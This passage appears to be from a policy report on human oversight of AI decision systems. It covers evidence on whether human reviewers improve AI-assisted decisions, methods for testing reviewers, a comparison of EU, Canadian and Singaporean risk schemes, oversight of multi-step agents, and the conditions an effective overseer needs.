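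On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One group of experiments in the collection shows the split especially well because the AI was 73% accurate in every task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. At the AI's level of accuracy, the override test requires a ratio of only 2.7, which people met for birds but not for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

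Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer experiments on generative AI have had similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read these experiments, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely different set of studies. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether a person adds anything to the AI.

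Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) warn that many experiments measured only overall accuracy, and that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth having even if she lowers it. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers had conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right.

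When people got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3, though the interval includes zero). Giving explanations without feedback was associated with clearly worse results (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. But where the right answers become known anyway, giving feedback takes little extra effort, so a deployer could reasonably try it without waiting for better evidence.

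Some studies give enough detail to show where accuracy is lost. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether police would rearrest a defendant. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, it was right and the person disagreed with it, and people switched to its answer in only 34% of these cases. In another 13%, it was wrong and the person disagreed with it, and people kept their own answer in 80% of these cases.

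In 1,000 cases, people would have rejected the AI's right answer about 139 times and its wrong answer about 104 times, lowering accuracy from 77% to roughly 73.5%. This calculation is rough because it averages very different tasks and assumes that nobody switched away from an answer the AI agreed with. In some of the ten sets, people with advice may well have beaten the AI. Still, the calculation shows that people who are good at resisting bad advice can lower accuracy if they also resist good advice.

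*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives a starker example. People who saw the output of a lie detector with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They must have overridden at least about 15% of its correct outputs, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Lie detection is close to the worst task to give a human reviewer, because most people are poor at spotting lies.

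A person who judges advice poorly can still have useful knowledge. On the same ten datasets, Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. By the same rough calculation as before, the procedure is about as accurate as the AI alone. Larger groups may do better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written patient cases in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

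### Judges who override bail algorithms

People might judge better when making real decisions with serious consequences than in an experiment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

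It is hard to measure whether these overrides improved decisions, because a judge may override the algorithm simply to release more people, which is a difference in policy rather than a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct that would have occurred had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

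But some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, and nobody can observe whether they would have missed court if released. The court's rota assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the misconduct rate among the people they released is roughly the rate for that whole group. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate the rate for everyone below each score.

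At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the 69% is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that the rate among those they detained would have been roughly 9%, so the detained defendants seem to have been much safer to release than the people the judges let go.

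The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants. They were also similar in experience, politics and gender, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of somebody else arrested for a violent crime while on release.

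This is unusually strong evidence on overrides in real decisions, and the findings held up when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted offences by their social cost. But the judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, so the results can't show what a judge might learn by listening to a defendant. The law also required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the results may not apply to sentencing, where a judge may pursue several aims.

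The most useful finding for a deployer may be that judges' skill varied so much and that the differences lasted. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. An organisation could in principle find its good reviewers and let only them override. But even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates were generally too imprecise to tell how well a particular judge did. An organisation with fewer cases per reviewer will need a more direct test.

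### Why a reviewer can misuse good advice

Part of the trouble may be that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor's examination and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Taken alone, a flag from either one means the patient has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag him and they rely on different evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray as the doctor, its agreement adds nothing. The chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will be far too confident.

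Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the source of the disease figures. In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the penalty is the square of her error. Information comes in many small pieces. She has some of them and the AI has some, and they may have a few in common. The share of the AI's pieces that she already has is *s*. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, measures how exact an estimate is. The model has three precisions: *b* for background knowledge, *h* for the person's own information and *a* for the AI's.

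The expected penalty is 1/(*b* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*b* + *a*) for the AI alone. For a person who sees the AI's estimate and treats it as independent of her own, it is

1/(*b* + *h* + *a*) + 2*sa*/(*b* + *h* + *a*)²

The second term is the benefit lost because her information overlaps with the AI's. If they share no information, this term is zero and she gains the full benefit of both.

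If less than half of the AI's information is old news to her, its advice always helps her. If more than half is, its advice helps only when *a* exceeds (*b* + *h*)(2*s* − 1), and a weaker AI makes her worse than she was alone. The AI alone does better than the person with advice once

2*sa*(*b* + *a*) > *h*(*b* + *h* + *a*)

As the AI improves, the left side grows with the square of *a* and the right side only in a straight line, so a good enough AI always gets there. The table works this out for a person whose own information and background knowledge both have a precision of 1:

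| Share of the AI's information she already has | Advice helps her when the AI's precision is above | The AI alone beats her with advice when its precision is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.95 |

With 80% overlap, having the person decide with the AI's advice is never the best choice. She should work alone until the AI becomes better than she is, and then the AI should work alone.

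Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform people advised by AI if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way. The second condition matters because a person who properly allowed for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would never do worse with advice than without it. The model also describes only one kind of mistake. People in the ten datasets rejected correct advice two times out of three, which looks more like stubbornness than like too much trust in advice that repeats what they already know. The model's practical lesson, that a reviewer is most valuable when she has information the system lacks, still seems sound. By that reasoning, a radiologist who can see the patient's history is a better check than one who sees only the same image as the AI.

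### Testing a reviewer at work

The easiest number to collect is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer accepts, but by itself it doesn't measure whether she improves decisions. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer accepts 95% of its outputs, and so overrides 50 in every 1,000. If all 50 were wrong and she corrected them, she raised accuracy to 95%. If she picked them at random, she fixed about 5 mistakes and spoiled about 45 right answers, which lowered accuracy to about 86%. With a 98% accurate system, a perfect reviewer would agree 98% of the time and someone who approved everything without looking would agree 100% of the time, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their agreement rates.

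Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to checking. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences a judge could face. Following the official advice may protect her from some of the blame if a defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

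Checking the overrides is more informative. For yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer raises accuracy if and only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the example at the start, 60 of her 105 overrides were right with the weaker system and only 12 of 61 with the better one. The organisation already has the system's original output on record, so an expert needs to work out the right answer only for the cases she changed, ideally without knowing which answer was hers. The 95% interval for 60 out of 105 is about 48% to 66%, which includes 50%, so even 1,000 cases might not be enough to show whether she helps.

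Checking overrides does not show what she let through. For that, the organisation can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the cases she reviews. It takes cases with established answers, gives some of them a wrong output, mixes them into her normal work and counts how many she overrides. It also has to intercept them before they affect anybody. If she catches 45 of 60, her detection rate is 75%. A 95% interval for a share *x* of *n* cases is

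[*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. (Statisticians call this the Wilson interval.) For 45 of 60 it runs from about 63% to 84%.

The organisation also needs to estimate her false override rate in the same way, using outputs it knows to be right. Suppose she overrides 20 of 400, or 5%, with an interval from about 3.3% to 7.6%. Her ratio is then 15, but it could plausibly be as low as 8 or as high as 25. If the system is 90% accurate, she needs a ratio of 9, so she probably helps. If it is 98% accurate, she needs 49, so she almost certainly lowers accuracy. A fairly small test can therefore be enough when her ratio is far from the one she needs.

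A test that counts only the errors a reviewer catches rewards her for being suspicious of everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends including statements that are surprising but true, and scoring reviewers on whether they leave those statements alone. The paper comes from the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of this kind, and its evidence comes from simulated candidates, but some of its practical findings are useful. When the designers told an AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused every time and sometimes explained why, which gave the trick away. They now use ordinary code to insert errors into the model's drafts. They also found that the model could correct all the errors in a draft when it had the source, so if a reviewer has a chatbot open in another window, the test may measure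 the chatbot's skill instead of hers.

Averages can also hide a reviewer who does well only when the system does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

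Seeded errors also have to be as hard to catch as real ones. A system's natural mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, which people also get wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, when the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen its answer made the same mistake as the AI more than half the time. Planting errors in easy cases will therefore make the reviewer look better than she is. The system's past mistakes are probably the best errors to plant.

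### Rare errors

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. At airport security, for example, almost no bag contains a weapon, and in laboratory versions of the task people miss a much larger share of weapons when they are rare than when they are common. Searchers who hardly ever find anything give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise the alarm. Wanting stronger evidence is partly rational, since the rule from signal detection theory recommends it. But a reviewer's detection rate is therefore likely to fall as the system gets better, so the second row of the table at the start may overstate how many errors she fixes. Her false override rate may fall as well, so the net effect has to be measured.

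A test in which half the outputs are wrong will give a misleading detection rate for a job in which one in fifty is wrong. Yet if seeded errors made up 2% of the cases, the reviewer would have to work through 3,000 cases to meet 60 of them. An organisation can spread the test over months of ordinary work, much as airports project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. If it does, the measured rate applies only while the seeding continues, and detection may fall if the organisation stops after a good result.

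### Requiring trials before deployment

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher argued in The Parliament Magazine that the law should require evidence that human reviewers improve decisions. The proposal assumed that people would be able to oversee high-risk systems. The article cites the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm's recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. This is a reason not to expect too much from practice alone.

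The researcher wanted randomised controlled trials to become part of the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. The trials would test whether people can use the system's good advice and reject its bad advice. If a system had biases that overseers could not correct, nobody should use it in that form. The Act the EU eventually adopted requires human oversight but no such trials.

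In a trial, the provider would assign cases at random to the system alone, to a person alone, or to the two together, and compare the results. Random assignment is most useful where the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right, as when a judge detains someone. But detecting the improvement from 90% to 91.5% in the example at the start would take roughly 6,000 cases in each group, more than many small deployers could supply. Where letting the system decide alone would be dangerous, the trial could use past cases with known outcomes.

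A good trial result would not hold indefinitely, because reviewers in a trial are fresh and know they are being watched, and a later update can change the system's accuracy. The bail judges also differed so much that a court could learn little about any one of them from a good average. A trial before deployment would therefore work best if it were followed by tests with seeded errors.

If a trial shows that reviewers make a system's decisions worse, the organisation could drop either the reviewers or the system. Comparing the system alone with a person alone helps to decide which to drop, which is a good reason to include both groups in the trial.

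## Matching the amount of oversight to the risk

Tests and trials can show that a reviewer is good at her job, but not which decisions she should review. An email company couldn't have someone approve every message, however good she was at spotting wrongly blocked ones. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to make oversight proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust arrangements for high-risk uses and possibly lighter ones elsewhere. Few people disagree with this, but it is hard to apply when choosing between having a person approve each decision, having her watch and step in, auditing a sample afterwards, and doing no routine review.

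### Six criteria

Severity and reversibility come first, because they determine how much damage a mistake does before someone corrects it. Suppose a system makes *n* decisions a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and *t* days pass before anyone checks. Then about

*n* × *e* × *t*

wrong decisions take effect in the meantime. With 200 decisions a day, 1% of them wrong and a monthly audit, that is 60. If each costs €50 to put right, the total is €3,000, while paying someone €40 an hour to spend three minutes on each of the month's 6,000 decisions would cost €12,000. Auditing is clearly the better choice. If each of the 60 mistakes costs a family its home, it clearly isn't.

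An audit also has to sample enough cases to find the mistakes. If a fraction *e* of decisions are wrong, a random sample of about 3/*e* cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. An auditor therefore needs roughly 300 cases if 1% of decisions are wrong, and 3,000 if 0.1% are. This makes audits a weak protection against rare, serious errors.

The third criterion is the time available to act. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes keeping a human in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. For example, a researcher would confirm an AI system's choice of patients for a clinical trial, but the system would process reports of non-serious side effects by itself and pass any it couldn't handle to a person. The paper acknowledges that review can cause delay in an emergency, but it understates the problem, because the most dangerous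 situations often leave no time for approval. A deployer then has to rely on limits set in advance, or on someone who can cancel the action once it has started.

Human approval becomes a formality when there are too many cases to review properly. Reading 500 CVs at three minutes each takes 25 hours. If the employer allows only two hours, the reviewer has about 14 seconds per CV, and she would do better to spend the time reading 40 of them properly.

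An existing check, such as a doctor who will look at the same scan anyway, can reduce the need for further oversight only if it can catch the mistake in question. Job interviews, for example, can catch weak candidates the software shortlisted but not good ones it rejected, because those candidates are never interviewed.

Finally, the system's performance without a reviewer matters, because under the cost-weighted override test, a reviewer of a very accurate system can do more harm than good.

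| Form of oversight | Where it fits | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Mistakes are serious and hard to undo, and the reviewer has time to look properly | Waiting causes harm, or the volume forces her to rush |
| Watching and stepping in | The action takes long enough for someone to notice and stop it | The damage is done at once, or problems are so rare that attention fades |
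| Auditing afterwards | Someone can undo mistakes, and they are common enough to appear in a sample | Mistakes are rare and irreversible |
| No routine review | Mistakes are cheap, and the people affected notice them and can fix them | The people affected never find out |

Some of these facts can be changed. For example, an email provider can make its spam filter's mistakes reversible by moving suspected spam to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting it. This probably protects users more than any reviewer could.

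### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. It bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily, requires transparency from certain others, and leaves the rest unregulated, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A system in the first group is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether its system is exempt,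 and must document its reasons and register the system. The authorities can ask to see the assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

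In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a lawyer who thinks the Act overregulates calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That seems fair about oversight. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes, and none alters the Act's requirements for human oversight.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged CV screening tool from 2027 indefinitely, although a newer tool that does the same job would have to comply. The risk to candidates is the same either way, so an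 employer should not treat the exemption as evidence that its tool needs no oversight.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

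Suppose each of the two checkers wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the same blurred photograph misleads them both, the figure could be as high as 30%, so requiring them to check separately does not guarantee much. The rule also means missing more true matches. If each checker confirms 90% of true matches, two independent checkers will both confirm only 81%. The rule is still worthwhile if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one.

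However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider requiring two checkers disproportionate. This exception is odd, because a false match by the police can put an innocent person in jail, as it did in Detroit.

### Canada's score

Canada gives each system used in federal administrative decisions an impact level. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines the levels and attaches requirements to them:

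| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | People must be able to intervene along the way, and a human makes the final decision |
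| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III |

*Progress on AI in government*, a Canadian government page, records that an amendment of 24 June 2025 strengthened the directive's rules on transparency, senior accountability and testing. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, still describes human involvement as increasing with the impact level. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision, so an office cannot avoid the directive by adding a person.

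The level comes from a questionnaire. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and a system reaches Level III at 51% of the maximum. Another 41 questions cover precautions such as consultation, data quality and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can take 15% off its risk score.

This is more precise than a list of uses, but reassuring answers about data or project management can offset the danger of the decision itself in the score. Questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points. In an extreme case that no real system would match, a system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no points elsewhere would score about 36% and land in Level II, where nobody has to check its decisions.

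A system with 95 points scores 56%, which is Level III. The deduction for good precautions lowers that to 48%, which is Level II, and so removes the requirement that a human make the final decision. Some precautions deserve credit because they prevent mistakes, but protecting someone's privacy doesn't make it easier to reverse a wrong decision about her. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would be safer, since not knowing how a system could cause harm is a reason to watch it more closely.

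### Singapore's grid

Singapore's framework is voluntary and simpler. According to *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (greentfrapp, 2019), a summary of the first edition, an organisation places its system on a grid by the probability and severity of harm. It uses the result to help choose between a human in the loop, a human over the loop and a human out of the loop, where the system has full control and nobody can override it. The PDPC's "over the loop" is close to what others call "on the loop".

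Computer Weekly reports that DBS Bank considered the grid for a model that screens transactions for money laundering, and chose the middle option to give the model some autonomy in its decisions.

Separating probability from severity is useful because frequent small errors are a reason to improve the software, while a rare disaster is a reason to add a safeguard that works even when the software fails. But the grid relies on the organisation's own estimates, and a bank that has never looked for wrongly blocked customers may believe there are hardly any. The grid also leaves out volume and the time available.

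### Sorting four applications

**A spam filter** makes many mistakes, but most of them are harmless. If a company receives 50,000 messages a day, checking each one for five seconds would take about 69 hours of work a day. Recipients can check their own spam folders, and they can do it better than a reviewer who doesn't know what they were expecting. The only routine review needed is watching the overall rate of complaints. But if a lost message would have legal consequences, as in an inbox that receives appeals with a deadline, someone should go through the spam folder every day.

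**CV screening** also sorts a large pile of documents, but rejected candidates rarely learn that the software made a mistake, and the job soon goes to somebody else. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and shortlists ten. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview. The interviews will test those ten anyway, so she should spend her time on the 490 rejections, starting with the borderline ones and adding a random sample. If 5% of the rejections are mistakes, reading 60 at random gives her about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

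Sampling may not satisfy the law, though, because the software alone still rejects everyone whose CV she doesn't read. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when in practice the tools were making solely automated ones. An employer that relies on sampling should check whether one of the exceptions for solely automated decisions applies.

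**Chest X-ray triage** software moves worrying scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. A mistake does harm by delaying a reading, and that delay could be very serious. Having a person approve each change to the queue would defeat the purpose, since they would have to look at the scan to do so. It makes more sense to set a maximum wait for scans that the software didn't flag, have someone watch the queue, and audit how long patients with urgent findings waited. If the hospital later lets the software report normal scans by itself, a radiologist will no longer check those scans, and the hospital has to reconsider how much oversight the software needs.

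A person should approve each decision by software to end a welfare benefit before it takes effect. This is the clearest case for requiring approval, because the office can repay the money later but can't undo an eviction, and an appeal comes after the harm has started. There is also usually time for someone to review the file. The same software could probably renew benefits without approval, though a mistaken renewal can still cause some harm if the office later demands the money back.

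The schemes treat the four applications differently. The places on Singapore's grid are estimates, and another organisation might reasonably choose others.

| Application | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | Singapore's grid | What the criteria suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Unregulated | Normally outside its scope | Low severity, high probability | No routine review |
| CV screening | High-risk, from December 2027 | Covers federal hiring, at a level that depends on the score | Medium severity, high probability | A person reads borderline rejections and a sample of the rest |
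| Chest X-ray triage | High-risk, from August 2028 | Outside its scope, as a diagnosis is not an administrative decision | High severity, low probability | Someone watches the queue, with a limit on waiting |
| Ending a benefit | High-risk, from December 2027 | Probably Level III, with a human final decision | High severity, low to medium probability | A person approves each termination |

The EU and Canada disagree most on CV screening. The EU requires human oversight of it by name, while a Canadian department whose tool was rated Level II could let it reject people without human review. Canada is stricter on benefits. The AI Act requires oversight but doesn't require a person to approve each termination, although the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions may have that effect. The Act also gives X-ray triage and ending a benefit the same label, even though they need different oversight.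 A deployer can use the label to find out what the law requires, but still has to work through the criteria to decide what oversight each use needs.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent makes many decisions within one task, and their risks vary. It may read a hundred files, which harms nobody, and then send one email that no one can take back. Small risks also build up. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

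Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology lab that tests coding agents. They describe three ways to oversee an agent, each with a different drawback.

Auditing an agent's work afterwards means reconstructing what it did, and most of the time goes into reading. In one study, researchers asked a system of five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. Although the question was simple, the agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

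Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a bad method. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to stand for the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the researchers found the problem only when they reviewed the steps. With other flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

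Live monitoring means watching the agent work, so that someone can stop it before a small mistake spreads. The overseer has to do the same interpretation, but under time pressure. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few telling signs instead of everything. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher can see at once from a simple graph if the data have gone badly wrong. But such signs miss subtler errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

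Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. It can prevent damage that an audit would find too late, but someone has to predict what might go wrong and write it down. The laboratory's researchers argued about how much to specify. Short instructions left the agent to guess at the method, but writing detailed ones meant doing much of the scientific work for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but it produced more text with detailed ones and so cost more to run.

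Most deployers will need some of each, and can choose between them by whether an action is reversible. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises having a person confirm any action that changes a system, such as sending, publishing or spending, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. If 190 of an agent's 200 actions only read files or edit drafts, the person has to approve just ten. This also reduces the fatigue that makes people approve requests without reading them. According to Mondaq, Singapore's framework for agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), similarly recommends defining checkpoints for human approval, and adding regular audits and live monitoring.

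It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. In one of the Canadian guide's case studies, an agent drafts replies to members of the public. Certain replies automatically close the case in that office's software, so some people get incomplete service. The guide recommends denying the agent permission to change a case's status, pausing it automatically if it tries, and giving staff an easy way to reopen cases. Someone has to test for such side effects before deciding that an action needs no approval.

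### Small decisions that add up

The AI Act lists particular uses, so software that books meeting rooms for a welfare office is not high-risk just because of where it runs. The common objection that all these schemes label whole sectors is therefore only partly true. But harm does depend on the single decision, and decisions within one use can differ enormously, as renewing and ending a benefit do.

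Risk labels are still useful because a provider can know in advance that its product is on a list, and a regulator can check. Without them, deployers would rate the risk of their own decisions, including those deployers with the most to gain from light oversight. It seems better to have the label set the minimum oversight and add more when the facts of a case make it riskier. For example, a benefits office that normally lets software handle renewals could send one to a human reviewer whenever the new payment is much lower than the old one.

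The harder part of the objection is that small errors add up. Suppose a rounding error underpays 500,000 people by €1 a month. A three-minute review of one payment would cost €2, more than the mistake, so no single payment is worth reviewing. Yet the office is withholding €500,000 a month from people who need it. Reviewing every payment would still waste money, but one person could catch the error for almost nothing by checking the calculation before the office applies it to everyone, and again whenever it changes.

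Harm can also pile up on one person. A qualified applicant might send her CV to 20 employers, each with a 70% chance of rejecting her. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 reject her is less than one in a thousand. But if they all use the same software and it misreads a gap in her career, all 20 may reject her. Each employer sees only one ordinary rejection, so it is unlikely to notice the problem. The provider can more easily find the pattern by testing the software on careers with gaps and comparing results across its customers.

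The Canadian schemes partly account for this. The assessment tool suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles many cases or affects many people, and the guide on agents recommends limits on how fast an agent can act, because a small mistake can quickly become a mass email. A deployer can use the formula at the start of this section to decide how often to check and whether to limit the system's speed. If the deployer can tolerate 20 wrong decisions before someone notices, and the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, someone has to check every two days. If the deployer can't check that often, it should slow the system down.

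## What an overseer must know and be able to do

An organisation must decide who checks a system as well as how often, and job titles are a poor guide. A senior caseworker may be unable to stop the software from ending a payment, while the IT manager who could stop it may know nothing about disability benefits. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a better starting point in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and work out what a person would need in order to do that reliably.

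### Four conditions

They conclude that an overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to what the system does or to what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

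How much an overseer must know and be able to do depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button. For someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants, it might be enough to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

Suppose a benefits office's software recommends ending a man's housing benefit because it wrongly matched him with someone of the same name who moved abroad. A reviewer could fail to save his benefit in four ways.

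She might lack the power to change the outcome. For example, she sees the mistake and clicks "reject", but the payment system already ended the benefit overnight and nobody reads the rejections. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work.

She might lack the information she needs to spot the mistake. The reject button works, but her screen shows only "claimant has left the country", with nothing to suggest that the record belongs to somebody else.

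The overseer might lack self-control. She has the full file in front of her, but it is her three-hundredth that day and she has stopped taking in what she reads. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar problem in someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They treat this as a failure of oversight, whether or not the person is at fault.

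An overseer might also have the wrong intentions. She may notice a mistake that she could correct, but her bonus depends on how many cases she closes, and every rejection requires another form. Sterz and colleagues give the more extreme example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. They also describe a conflict without ill will, in which a manager has to invite only the best candidates to interview but is also responsible for making the hiring software fair. If fairness requires inviting people who look slightly weaker on paper, she has a reason to leave the software unfair.

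In all four cases the man loses his benefit and the records show that a human reviewed the decision, but the remedies differ. A fuller file would help the reviewer who lacked knowledge, but not the one whose rejections nobody reads.

### Moral responsibility

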